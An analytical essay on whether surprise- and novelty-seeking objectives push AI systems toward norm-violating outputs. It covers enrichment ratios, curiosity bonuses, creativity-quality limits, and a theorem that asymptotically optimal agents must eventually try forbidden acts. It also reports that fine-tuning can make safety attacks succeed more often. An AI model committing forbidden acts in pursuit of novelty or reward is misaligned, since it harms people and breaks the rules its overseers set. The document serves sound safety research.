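# Do Surprise and Novelty Objectives Drift Toward Norm-Violating Outputs?

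## What the question means and how it could be measured

Surprise and novelty objectives reward a system, during training or search, for outcomes that are improbable, badly predicted or unlike anything it has produced before. Engineers use them to get game-playing programs to explore, to evolve behaviours for robots, and to make the text of language models less repetitive. Many unacceptable outputs are also rare, so a system rewarded for the unexpected might increasingly produce what people forbid. In one case, an agent played the video game Montezuma's Revenge for points plus a bonus for unfamiliar states. Once it had collected the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a deadly skull and moving between laser gates. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues suggested that it did this because dangerous states are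 hard to reach and therefore stay rare in the agent's experience.

### What the objectives reward

Most of these objectives build on surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a given model assigned to an outcome. With logarithms to base 2, an outcome with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions of surprise and sorts them by what they measure: the mismatch between a prediction and an observation, the chance that the environment has changed, a mismatch that takes confidence into account, or the size of the change in belief. Some definitions rank outcomes identically. For example, surprisal and one minus the probability both rise as the probability falls. Surprisal and change in belief, however, can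 give different results. Every toss of a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, but after enough tosses, another one no longer changes what an observer believes about the coin.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The usual way to encourage novelty or surprise is an exploration bonus (also called a curiosity bonus), which is extra reward the agent gives itself for states it has rarely visited or predicts badly. The total reward at time $t$ is $r_t = e_t + i_t$, where $e_t$ comes from the environment (such as a game score) and $i_t$ is the bonus. In the simplest version, the agent receives a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$-th visit to a state, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth.

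Counting doesn't work when the inputs are images, because almost no image recurs exactly, so designers use prediction error instead. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) set the reward to the surprisal of the next observation, given the current one and the agent's action. They computed it as the squared error between predicted and actual features of the screen, and trained these agents without using the game score.

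A known flaw of rewarding prediction error is that an agent can collect the bonus forever by watching television static, which is unpredictable. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* describes an experiment in which a television with random channels, placed in a virtual maze, trapped the agent. One remedy is to reward learning progress, which is the improvement in the agent's predictions after a new observation, regardless of the size of the error. Static then soon earns nothing, but learning progress takes a lot of computation to measure. The agent in Montezuma's Revenge used a method that needs less computation. Its bonus was one neural network's error in predicting the output of a second, randomly initialised network. That output is always the same for a given screen, so the prediction target has no randomness that could trap the agent.

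Evolutionary methods measure novelty by distance. In novelty search, the method of Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), a program breeds candidates (neural networks that steer a walking robot, for example) and picks the parents of the next generation by novelty score, with no regard to progress toward a goal. The novelty score of a behaviour $x$ is its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours among behaviours already seen:

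$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour, from the current population or from an archive of earlier behaviours that were novel enough when they first appeared. The designer chooses the distance measure, which determines which differences in behaviour affect the score. If a walker's "behaviour" is only its final position, two different gaits that finish in the same place count as one behaviour, and anything objectionable along the way has no effect on the score.

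Creativity measures add a condition. Psychologists generally hold that a creative product is new, surprising and valuable, and Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, turned this into a training objective for language models. Their data consist of pairs of human answers, one of which raters judged more creative. Each pair counts in training with the weight

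$$\lambda_d\delta + \lambda_n\nu + \lambda_s\xi + \lambda_q\gamma,$$

where the Greek letters after the $\lambda$s are the preferred answer's scores for diversity, novelty, surprise and quality. The surprise score rises with the answer's surprisal under a separate language model. The quality score comes from a reward model, a network that developers trained to predict human preferences. Setting $\lambda_q$ to zero removes the explicit term for quality, though the raters' judgments still decide which answer of each pair the model learns to favour.

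The value condition matters because novel wording often does not strike readers as creative. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) collected 8,618 annotations of human and AI text from expert writers. N-gram novelty is high when a sequence of words does not occur in existing text. About 91% of the expressions in the top quarter on this measure did not strike the writers as creative.

Researchers have also used exploration bonuses to train language models on reasoning problems. *Count Counts* (2025) derives its bonus from counts, and *CDE* (2025) rewards answers that had low probability under the model that generated them. Both methods cap the bonus so that it cannot outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

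### Surprising relative to what

Each of these scores depends on more than the output. Surprisal depends on the model that assigned the probability, which may be the generator itself, a summary of the agent's own history, or the expectations of a human reader. These can give different results for the same output. For example, a phrase that a small language model almost never produces may be a cliché to the person reading it. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) makes the related criticism that surprisal treats "unlikely" as a proxy for "unexpected" and leaves out what the reader believed beforehand.

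*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things that are both new to a given observer and learnable by that observer. For an observer whose knowledge stops at some date, later outputs must keep getting harder to predict. An observer who has seen more of the history must also predict better than one who has seen less, which rules out random noise. For example, a system that designs aircraft may produce designs that are new to a mouse, but the mouse can't learn anything from them. An engineering student finds them new and learns from them, while a superintelligent alien might understand them perfectly and find nothing new. The Go program AlphaGo, another of the paper's examples, beat the best professional players with moves that were very surprising relative to professional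 play but broke no rule of Go.

For norm violations, it matters whether the model is a base model, trained only to predict text, or an aligned model, which developers have trained further, typically on human preferences. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs, each made up of a base model and its aligned version, on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people made in multi-round games such as bargaining, persuasion and negotiation. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, but on one-shot games aligned models won by about four to one. Shapira and colleagues suggest that alignment shifts a model toward behaviour that people endorse, while people in long games also bluff and retaliate.

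If they are right, the same act of retaliation will tend to have higher surprisal under the aligned model than under the base model. A study that measures surprisal with an aligned model may then find violations among the surprising outputs partly because developers trained that model to make violations improbable.

### Which norms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. In social psychology, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) separated descriptive norms, what most people do, from injunctive norms, what most people approve or disapprove of, and pointed out that the two can conflict. The paper studied littering. Dropping a wrapper in a park full of rubbish follows the descriptive norm but breaks the injunctive one. Giving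 away half one's salary breaks the descriptive norm, because few people do it, but follows the injunctive one.

The thesis is interesting only for injunctive norms, although a norm violation can also breach a descriptive one. Outputs that are surprising under a good model of what people do will break descriptive norms almost by definition, but whether they also break injunctive norms is an empirical question.

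The distinction is easy to lose in practice. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer agent, built on a language model, among agents that enforced a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol in every message. They refused to share their reasoning with a newcomer that broke the rule. When the group also had harmless habits that nobody enforced, newcomers copied those habits along with the rule, even when the experimenters penalised them for copying the habits. The study did not test language models as judges of other systems' outputs, but a judge with the same weakness would mark merely odd outputs as violations. Surprise and novelty objectives would then appear to drift toward norm violations even if they did not.

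The relevant injunctive norms fall roughly into safety limits (what a system may do to people, property or other computers), moral and social rules (such as those against cruelty, insult or deceit), and accuracy. Accuracy belongs on the list because many uses of AI require it and the people who build these objectives worry about it. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), which trains language models for creative association, reports that creative diversity can trade off against precision and warns against using its models for medical or legal work. *CDE* cites the risk of improbable but inaccurate answers as a reason for capping its bonus. Accuracy is also the norm that depends most on context, since a false sentence that is acceptable in a limerick would be a fault in a medical leaflet.

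Uselessness is different from norm violation. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), ratings of surprise and usefulness correlated at −0.64 for answers to a standard creativity test in which people or models propose unusual uses for everyday objects. This is good evidence that surprising ideas tend to be impractical, but it is not evidence about whether they violate norms. Similarly, in novelty search, a two-legged robot can earn a high score by falling down in a new way, which doesn't help it walk but harms no one.

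Incoherent outputs are similarly not violations in themselves. *Death of the Novel(ty)* found that in open-source language models, higher n-gram novelty went with text that made less sense in its context, but garbled text does not insult anyone or reveal secrets. Danger to the agent itself is not a violation either. The agent among the skulls risked a life in a video game, and the game's rules do not forbid that. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of a game, which made death "just another transition" for the agent.

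Researchers nevertheless use all of these as stand-ins, because game scores, lives lost and ratings of usefulness are easy to collect, while judgments of wrongness are hard to collect and disputed. With these stand-ins, researchers count harmless failures as bad and miss the worst cases. A working recipe for a poison, for example, is coherent, useful to the person who asked for it and safe for the machine that wrote it.

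### Enrichment, drift and three separate claims

Let $V$ be the event that an output violates a norm, and $S$ the event that it is surprising, for instance that its surprisal is in the top 1%. The enrichment ratio is the violation rate among surprising outputs divided by the violation rate among all outputs:

$$E = \frac{P(V \mid S)}{P(V)}$$

The ratio compares how often surprising outputs break a norm with how often all outputs do. A ratio of 1 means that surprising outputs are no more likely to break a norm than the rest. If 2% of all outputs and 6% of the surprising ones break a norm, the ratio is 3, but 94% of the surprising outputs still don't break one. The ratio means little without the cut-off for "surprising" and the model used to calculate the probabilities.

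Enrichment describes a fixed pile of outputs. Drift is about what happens when selection acts on the pile. Write $v(\lambda, t)$ for the violation rate of a system after $t$ rounds of training or search with weight $\lambda$ on novelty. Drift is a rise in

$$D(\lambda, t) = v(\lambda, t) - v(0, t)$$

as $\lambda$ or $t$ grows. Subtracting $v(0, t)$ takes out whatever would have happened anyway. With these two quantities the thesis comes apart into claims that can be true or false separately:

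1. Violations are enriched among all surprising outputs.
2. Violations are enriched among coherent surprising outputs, meaning those that survive a coherence filter (any step that discards meaningless or broken outputs). Here both rates in the ratio cover coherent outputs only.
3. Selection for novelty raises the share of violations over time.

Gibberish can make the first claim false while the second is true, because a lot of surprising nonsense that breaks no rule dilutes the violations. Enrichment does not guarantee drift. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ shrinks with every visit to a state, whether forbidden or permitted, so an agent may try a violation a few times and then stop. Violations can also become more frequent during training without enrichment, if the training weakens a model's safety for reasons unrelated to novelty.

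*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025), a position paper by Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, gives the best-developed version of the worry about time. It defines a failure of safety certification as a case where an observer at time $t$ estimates that the risk of some future output is acceptable, but the estimated risk of a still later output exceeds the threshold. This condition is weaker than drift because it requires only one later output above the threshold, which can occur even in a system whose violation rate is flat. Sheth and colleagues also concede that misalignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone, since it requires a separate notion of human values. Their formalism therefore includes a harm function that is independent of how predictable an output is.

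### What a fair test needs

A test of drift has to run the same system with and without the novelty term, as exploration research already does. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda and colleagues used the same learning algorithm to train agents with a novelty bonus and agents without one, and the mean scores in Montezuma's Revenge were 8,152 and 2,497. A test of drift would count violations in the two groups instead of comparing scores. For language models, *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) similarly measures the loss of safety relative to the model before fine-tuning, because some safety prompts are hard for any model and an absolute figure mixes that difficulty with the damage from training. It also shows that a model can keep its average loss of safety within a limit and still get worse on a sizeable fraction of prompts, so a test that reports only a mean could miss drift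 that affects only some prompts.

The measure of norm violation must not depend on the measure of novelty. Human raters should not see the surprisal scores, and they need instructions that distinguish "strange" from "wrong". An automated classifier needs to be tested on odd but harmless outputs, because one that flags everything unfamiliar will make norm violations look more common among novel outputs than they are. Ismayilzada and colleagues use one model for surprise and another for quality, which partly separates the two measures. But a reward model's quality score combines usefulness, style and acceptability, so a low score can't be traced to any one of them.

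Finally, the novelty-trained system should be compared with one optimised equally strongly for something else. This is essential for language models, because almost any further training can make them less safe. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned two models of 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on school mathematics, on sentiment classification and on code. Attacks designed to draw harmful answers out of the models succeeded more often afterwards, even though none of the training material was harmful. To attribute worse behaviour to the novelty objective, researchers therefore need to show that the novelty-trained model behaves worse than a copy of the same original trained equally hard on, say, arithmetic or brevity, and not only worse than the original.

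"The same amount" is hard to define. Two language models trained for the same number of steps can end up very different distances from where they started, so it makes more sense to match the change in their output probabilities. Evolutionary search has no single starting model to measure from, so the best available match is probably an equal number of evaluated candidates.

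## Probability arguments about rare and unacceptable outputs

Bayes' rule turns the enrichment ratio into a different ratio, which is easier to reason about and often easier to measure.

### What Bayes' rule settles

With $V$ for a violation and $S$ for a surprising output, the rule is $P(V \mid S) = P(S \mid V)\,P(V)/P(S)$. Dividing both sides by $P(V)$ gives

$$E = \frac{P(V \mid S)}{P(V)} = \frac{P(S \mid V)}{P(S)}$$

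Surprising outputs are more likely than the average output to be violations exactly when violations are more likely than the average output to be surprising. If 1% of all outputs count as surprising and 3% of violations do, a surprising output is three times as likely as the average output to be a violation. If only 0.5% of violations count as surprising, it is half as likely.

The ratio can't exceed $1/P(S)$, because $P(S \mid V)$ is at most 1. If "surprising" means the top 1% of outputs, the maximum is 100, and if it means the top 10%, the maximum is 10. A ratio of 8 is therefore close to the maximum in a study that uses the 10% cutoff but modest in one that uses the 1% cutoff. The ratio also can't exceed $1/P(V)$, because $P(V \mid S)$ is at most 1. If 20% of a system's outputs break a norm, the ratio can be at most 5.

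The first ceiling also provides a limited guarantee. If one output in a million is a violation and a designer keeps only the most surprising 1%, at most one in 10,000 of those will be a violation. Quantilization, a proposed safeguard, relies on the same bound. But the guarantee weakens as selection gets stricter. If the designer keeps only the most surprising output in a million, every output kept could be a violation without exceeding the bound.

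Chemists use this arithmetic to look for drugs. They score a large library of molecules by computer, then divide the share of active molecules among the top scorers by the share in the whole library. *DOCKSTRING* (2021) counts 0.1% of its library as active, so the largest possible ratio is 1,000. *An Improved Metric and Benchmark for Assessing the Performance of Virtual Screening* (2024) applies Bayes' rule as above, which lets researchers score a set of known active molecules and a set of random ones separately and compare the share of each that passes the cut-off.

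A study of norm violations could use the same method by measuring the surprisal of a collection of known violations and of a random sample of outputs. Researchers would then not have to label thousands of surprising outputs to find a handful of violations. But the known violations have to resemble the ones the system itself produces. If researchers collect the most shocking examples they can find, those will probably be more surprising than the system's typical violations, and the ratio will be too high.

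### An invented example

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs. In this invented example, 9,000 are ordinary and acceptable, 500 are surprising and acceptable, 400 are surprising and incoherent, and 100 are coherent violations. The table shows what happens when 50, 7 or 2 of the violations are surprising.

| | 50 surprising violations | 7 surprising violations | 2 surprising violations |
|---|---|---|---|
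| Violation rate among surprising outputs | 50/950 = 5.3% | 7/907 = 0.77% | 2/902 = 0.22% |
| Enrichment ratio (base rate 1%) | 5.3 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Violation rate among coherent surprising outputs | 50/550 = 9.1% | 7/507 = 1.4% | 2/502 = 0.40% |
| Enrichment ratio after a coherence filter (base rate 100/9,600 = 1.04%) | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.38 |

The three cases have the same number of violations and the same amount of nonsense. They differ only in whether the violations are rare or clichéd, which determines whether the ratio is above or below 1.

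Filtering out nonsense raises the ratio in every column. Nonsense makes up about 4 in 10 of the surprising outputs but only 4% of all outputs, so removing it raises the violation rate among surprising outputs much more than it raises the base rate. With 7 surprising violations, violations are under-represented among all surprising outputs but over-represented among the coherent ones. With 2, the ratio stays well below 1 even after filtering.

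This effect depends on the nonsense being surprising. *Death of the Novel(ty)* gives a real example, "the child who was at once a present fundamental fact but", which has high n-gram novelty and makes no sense in its context. But a language model can also get stuck repeating a phrase, which makes each repetition easy to predict. If the 400 incoherent outputs were loops like this, with low surprisal, the filter would lower the ratio in the first case from 9.1 to 8.7. Garbled text can also contain a slur, and then the filter removes violations along with the nonsense.

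### More ways to be bad than good

Arithmetic alone can't settle whether violations are rare or clichéd. A common argument tries to settle it from general considerations:

1. Of all the outputs a system could produce, far more are bad than good, because a good output has to meet many conditions and a bad one only has to fail one of them.
2. The usual outputs are mostly good, because people or training have already selected them.
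3. A departure from the usual lands more or less at random among the other possibilities.
4. So departures are mostly bad, and rewarding them raises the share of bad outputs.

The first premise is plausible for a broad sense of "bad". If an output has to meet 20 independent conditions and has a 90% chance of meeting each, only about 12% of outputs meet them all. But most of those conditions have nothing to do with norms. Suppose one of the 20 is "does not insult anyone" and the rest concern grammar, relevance, usefulness and so on. Then 10% of outputs are insulting, and adding more conditions unrelated to insults would make more outputs useless without changing that rate.

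The third premise fails for most real systems, because they don't depart from the usual at random. A language model that picks an unlikely next word still tends to pick one that fits the sentence. Many systems also select among their outputs. A program that produces a hundred odd designs and keeps the best one discards most of the bad ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Lawful Creativity* questions a related inference, that the most unexpected acts are the most creative because they convey the most information.

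Part of the argument still holds if it uses probabilities instead of the count of possibilities. Surprisal is a property of single outputs, and a category can be common even when each of its members is rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that acceptable outputs have 90% of the probability and share it equally among 900 sentences. Each sentence then has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a surprisal of about 10 bits. If violations share the other 10% equally among 10,000 sentences, each has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a surprisal of about 16.6 bits. Any cut-off between 10 and 16.6 bits therefore classes all the violations, and none of the acceptable outputs, as surprising. The enrichment ratio is then 10, the highest that the bound allows.

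But if the violations consist of ten stock phrases, each has a probability of 1 in 100 and a surprisal of only 6.6 bits, less than the acceptable sentences. So the number of distinct violations matters, but only in relation to their total probability and how varied the acceptable outputs are. That number also depends on what counts as distinct. If a designer measures novelty by meaning, 10,000 rewordings of one insult count as a single, very familiar output.

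Very good acts are also rare. Few people give a kidney to a stranger, and a good model of human behaviour would assign such an act a high surprisal. Suppose that in a hypothetical set of 1,000 acts, 980 are ordinary, 10 are outstandingly generous and 10 are cruel. If the 20 unusual acts count as surprising, cruel acts make up half of the surprising acts and 1% of all acts, so they are 50 times as common among surprising acts as among all acts. The same is true of generous acts.

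Generosity is therefore a counterexample to the claim that departures from the norm are mostly worse, but not to the claim that selecting for rarity increases the share of unacceptable outputs. Selecting only for rarity increases the share of both very generous and very cruel acts, and data on what people do is needed to determine which group is larger. Selecting for value as well can keep the generous acts and drop the cruel ones.

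*Calibrated Surprise* (2026), a paper on creative writing, starts from much the same premise as the argument above and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Excellent writing has to satisfy constraints of every kind at once, so very few choices survive, and according to the paper these are the ones a reader without the constraints in mind would find least predictable. Its example is *The Godfather*, which presented criminals as dignified when audiences expected them to be contemptible. The paper measures this kind of surprise as mutual information:

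$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about the writer's choice, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty left once the constraints $Y$ are known. If 1,024 continuations are equally likely beforehand and the constraints narrow them to two equally likely ones, the result is 10 − 1 = 9 bits. A random string of words scores close to zero, however improbable it is, because knowing the constraints does not help predict it.

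The paper goes too far in treating the link between excellence and unpredictability as a mathematical necessity. For example, 17 × 23 has only one correct answer, and anyone who can multiply will predict it. Still, the paper's reasoning exposes a gap in the "more ways to be bad" argument, because the scarcity of good outputs is no reason to expect them among the usual ones.

Many violations are ordinary. People exaggerate on their CVs and drive above the speed limit, and phishing emails reuse the same few sentences about a suspended account. A model that has seen thousands of those emails can easily predict the next one. For such violations, $P(S \mid V)$ is small and the ratio falls below 1, as in the last column of the table. A reward for novelty would steer a system away from the standard phishing email, but it might steer it toward a new kind of fraud. A fall in the number of violations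 could then hide an increase in their severity.

The second premise, that usual outputs are mostly good, is partly a claim about training data. If a language model were trained only on a forum where most replies are insults, an insult would have low surprisal and a courteous reply high surprisal, so a reward for surprise would favour courtesy. Researchers have to measure whether offensive jokes, for instance, are rare or common in a given model's outputs.

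Successful alignment training then makes violations less probable, and so more surprising. This can raise the enrichment ratio even while the violation rate among surprising outputs falls. For example, if training lowers the overall violation rate from 10% to 0.1% and the ratio rises from 0.5 to 20, the rate among surprising outputs drops from 5% to 2%.

The second premise is fairly safe to assume for an aligned model, and the case for enrichment is stronger than for a base model. This is because of the aligned model's training, and it would be true even if there were as many ways to be good as to be bad.

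### Varshney's limit on novelty and quality

*Mathematical limit theorems for computational creativity* (2019), by the information theorist Lav Varshney, gives a more careful mathematical treatment of the tradeoff between novelty and quality. It studies systems that combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways, and derives a limit on how much novelty and quality such a system can achieve together.

Novelty here is mainly Bayesian surprise, which measures how much a new item changes the distribution of what is already known. The starting point is an inspiration set, a collection of existing works such as recipes. If $p$ is the distribution of elements in that set and $p'$ is the distribution after the new item joins it, one way to write Bayesian surprise is as the relative entropy

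$$\mathrm{KL}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_x p'(x) \log_2 \frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}$$

This change can shrink while surprisal stays the same, as with repeated tosses of a fair coin. Suppose a small cookbook uses butter nine times and saffron once. One more use of saffron changes the shares from 90% butter and 10% saffron to about 82% and 18%, for a Bayesian surprise of 0.044 bits. In a cookbook with the same proportions and 100 times as many entries, one more use of saffron yields about 0.0000065 bits. The surprisal of saffron is 3.3 bits in both cookbooks.

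*Towards Defining, Measuring, and Leveraging Creativity in AI Applications* (2026) treats this as a defect because the change in belief becomes negligible when prior knowledge is large. It therefore prefers measures based on probability or on the distance between prediction and observation. In Varshney's theory, the limit depends directly on the maturity of the creative field, and so on the size of its existing body of work. Varshney and Varshney (2023), in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, explain that a young field has a small inspiration set and many unexplored ideas, which leaves room for more combinations of novelty and quality.

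The limit resembles the capacity–cost function of information theory, which gives the greatest rate at which a transmitter can send information within a budget, such as a fixed amount of power. A simplified version for creativity is

$$N(q) = \max \big\{\, \mathbb{E}[n(A)] \;:\; \mathbb{E}[u(A)] \ge q \,\big\}$$

where $A$ is an item the system produces, $n$ is its novelty, $u$ is its quality, and the maximum covers every mix of items the system could produce. Raising the required quality $q$ rules out some mixes and adds none, so the greatest achievable novelty can only fall or stay the same.

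Suppose a cook knows two dishes, one with quality 9 and novelty 1, the other with quality 3 and novelty 5. If the average quality must be at least 6, the most novel mix is half of each, with an average novelty of 3. If it must be at least 8, the cook can serve the second dish at most one time in six, and the average novelty falls to about 1.7. But if the cook learns a third dish with quality 9 and novelty 5, there is no longer any need to trade quality for novelty. The limit applies to the best possible system, and any system short of it can improve both quality and novelty. Varshney and Varshney's claim that higher quality implies lower novelty on average holds for systems already at the limit.

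Varshney extended the result to audiences with different tastes and to cases where the system must estimate quality from samples. Requiring a work to communicate an intention may also reduce its quality, its novelty or both, according to a 2020 follow-up summarised in *Artistic Autonomy in AI Art* (Issak, 2021).

Some experiments support a trade-off between novelty and usefulness. *CreativityNeuro* tested a method that amplifies the weights that matter more to a language model for creative prompts than for ordinary ones. The method made answers to the unusual-uses test more original and surprising but less useful. The paper attributes the loss of usefulness to a trade-off already present in the unmodified models' answers. In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) trained language models of about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters on an artificial network of concepts,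 in which each link carries a letter. The models had to find a route between two concepts that included certain letters and avoided others. Longer routes and rarer letters counted as more novel. As the researchers added requirements, the novelty of the routes fell at all three sizes. The smaller models' failures were overwhelmingly links or concepts that did not exist. At 100 million parameters, these errors were much less frequent, and invalid paths were almost as common as they were.

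A forbidden letter works a little like a prohibition, so the same task could test for enrichment by checking whether novel routes use forbidden letters more often. Schapiro and colleagues instead measured how novelty changes with the number of requirements. But their scoring suggests one way enrichment could arise, because a longer route has more chances to use a forbidden letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely at each step and one was forbidden, a route of 5 steps would include it 18% of the time and a route of 20 steps 54% of the time. The same problem arises in text if a designer adds up surprisal over all the words without correcting for length.

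### Why lost quality is not yet a broken norm

Quality in these theorems is whatever the designer chooses to measure. *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity* (2013), an earlier project on computer-generated recipes, measured the pleasantness of the flavour. That score doesn't measure harm, since a bland soup can be harmless and a delicious one can contain an undeclared allergen that could kill a guest. A theorem about novelty and pleasantness therefore implies nothing about how often a system produces dangerous recipes.

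Varshney and Varshney keep the two separate. They treat safety as an additional constraint on what a system may produce and argue that, like any constraint, it shrinks the region of achievable novelty and quality. In the simplified formula, the constraint keeps the violation rate below some limit $b$. Raising the limit can't reduce the greatest achievable novelty, since it only adds options, but it increases that novelty only if some violations are more novel than the acceptable outputs of similar quality. For example, banning a soup that contains an allergen reduces the greatest achievable novelty if the soup is the most original dish on the menu, but not if it is a standard tomato soup. Applying the theorem therefore still requires $P(S \mid V)$, which has to come from data.

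Accuracy is the exception, because if the quality of an answer is its truth, any loss of quality violates the norm. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, describe a trade-off in which raising the temperature makes a language model's accurate but repetitive outputs more diverse and also adds errors. They also argue that a model with finite capacity has to compress what it learns, which causes errors especially on arbitrary details such as dates or the attributes of little-known people.

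Even so, a rare question does not always get a rare answer. A model asked where an obscure French poet was born may well answer "Paris", which is the most predictable reply and quite possibly wrong.

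## Theory of exploration: what an agent that must try everything will do

Arithmetic can't settle how many surprising outputs break a norm, but it can be proved without data that one class of learning agents will try forbidden acts. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible in any computable world. They proved that such an agent has to keep trying everything, and that in a dangerous world this destroys or incapacitates it.

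### The guarantee

At each step, the agent in the theorem chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its environment is whatever determines the probabilities of those observations and rewards. The environment is computable if a program could calculate these probabilities to any desired accuracy.

Let $G^\pi(h_t)$ be the future reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect after the history $h_t$. This total gives less weight to later rewards, on a scale where the maximum reward forever counts as 1. Let $G^*(h_t)$ be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

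$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\big[G^*(h_t)-G^\pi(h_t)\big]=0$$

Weak asymptotic optimality only requires the average of this gap over all steps so far to shrink to zero. Suppose one lever gives a point two times in three and another gives a point one time in three. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the worse lever goes to zero, while a weakly optimal agent may keep pulling it as long as those pulls' share of the total shrinks to zero.

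Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position. An agent at the bottom of an inescapable well meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there. Researchers already knew that agents built for a stricter standard, which compares them with the best possible result from the beginning, fall into traps wherever traps exist. The theorem is more troubling because it applies to agents that meet only the weaker standard, and they are doomed too.

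### Why the agent keeps trying

The proof relies on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven Assumption. Under this assumption, no course of action in the true environment brings the agent's value permanently close to 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not nearly all the time.

Suppose an agent has pressed a red button 50 times without benefit and never presses it again. A second world could behave exactly like the first until the 51st press, then give the maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both worlds, so it also stops at 50 presses in the second. Every time it passes the button there, it is one press away from a value of 1 but gets less. This gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal in the second world. But that world is computable, so this contradicts the guarantee that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every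 computable world. The agent must therefore press the button a 51st time, and the same argument then applies to the 52nd.

Cohen and colleagues extend this from single actions to plans of any finite length and call the result the Try Everything Lemma. It covers any plan that a program could carry out and any kind of situation that a program could recognise. If the situation keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent will infinitely often start the plan there and follow it for any chosen number of steps. As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether jumping from high enough would enable him to fly. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he never tested the idea, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to jump.

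A plan can fail when the agent tries it, so the theorem also depends on a definition of opportunity. An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation recurs forever and a fixed plan of $k$ steps, started in that situation, causes the event with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ every time. After $n$ separate attempts, the probability that the event still hasn't happened is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, that is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Since the agent makes infinitely many attempts, the probability falls to zero. This gives the theorem that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

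An event can become inaccessible without becoming impossible. If its chance of happening is 1 in 4 at the first opportunity, 1 in 8 at the second, 1 in 16 at the third and so on, the chance eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. These chances add up to only one half, so the event has at least an even chance of never happening.

The paper's title refers to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if that event becomes inaccessible, reasoning that an advanced agent in the real world that can no longer destroy itself has lost much of its capacity. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker result, in which opportunities for the event must make up a positive share of all steps in the long run.

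### A norm violation as the event

The theorem holds for any event defined by the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. To show that even a vague event qualifies, Cohen and colleagues suggest defining destruction as the set of histories that a particular person would very probably judge to contain it. Norm violations can be defined the same way, by having the person judge whether the agent did something forbidden. An asymptotically optimal agent will then either commit the violation or lose all lasting opportunity to commit it. A locked cabinet could remove the opportunity to steal medicines. But an agent that can send messages can usually insult or deceive someone, and many such agents would be useless if they couldn't send messages.

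The theorem describes behavior in the limit and gives no rate. An agent with ten possible actions has $10^{20}$ sequences of 20 steps, and trying each one once at a million sequences per second would take about 3 million years. If a violation requires one particular 20-step sequence, the theorem can hold even if the agent never commits it in the lifetime of any real machine.

Trying an act infinitely often also does not imply trying it at a high rate. An agent that tries a forbidden act at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stops trying it, but does so only 6 times in the first million steps. Cohen and colleagues describe three known agents with the guarantee, and all three explore less as they learn. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore according to how much information they expect to gain. If their initial uncertainty is finite, there is only a finite amount to learn, so they explore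 less and less often. Violations committed purely to find out what happens should therefore become rarer too, which is the opposite of drift. However, the agent will keep committing violations that earn reward after it has finished exploring.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. If returning a lost wallet stays accessible, the agent will eventually return one. An agent that commits one theft for every thousand unfamiliar but harmless acts satisfies the theorem, and so does an agent with those proportions reversed. The theorem therefore shows that the agent will eventually commit violations, but it does not determine the enrichment ratio.

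An agent that tries everything will produce some norm-violating outputs, but a further premise is needed to show that it will overproduce them. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) offer one in their discussion of side effects in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They expect a random change to the world to be more likely very bad than very good, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. This is plausible for an office full of vases and electrical sockets, but less so where the existing arrangement is objectionable. An exploring agent's choices also aren't random changes.

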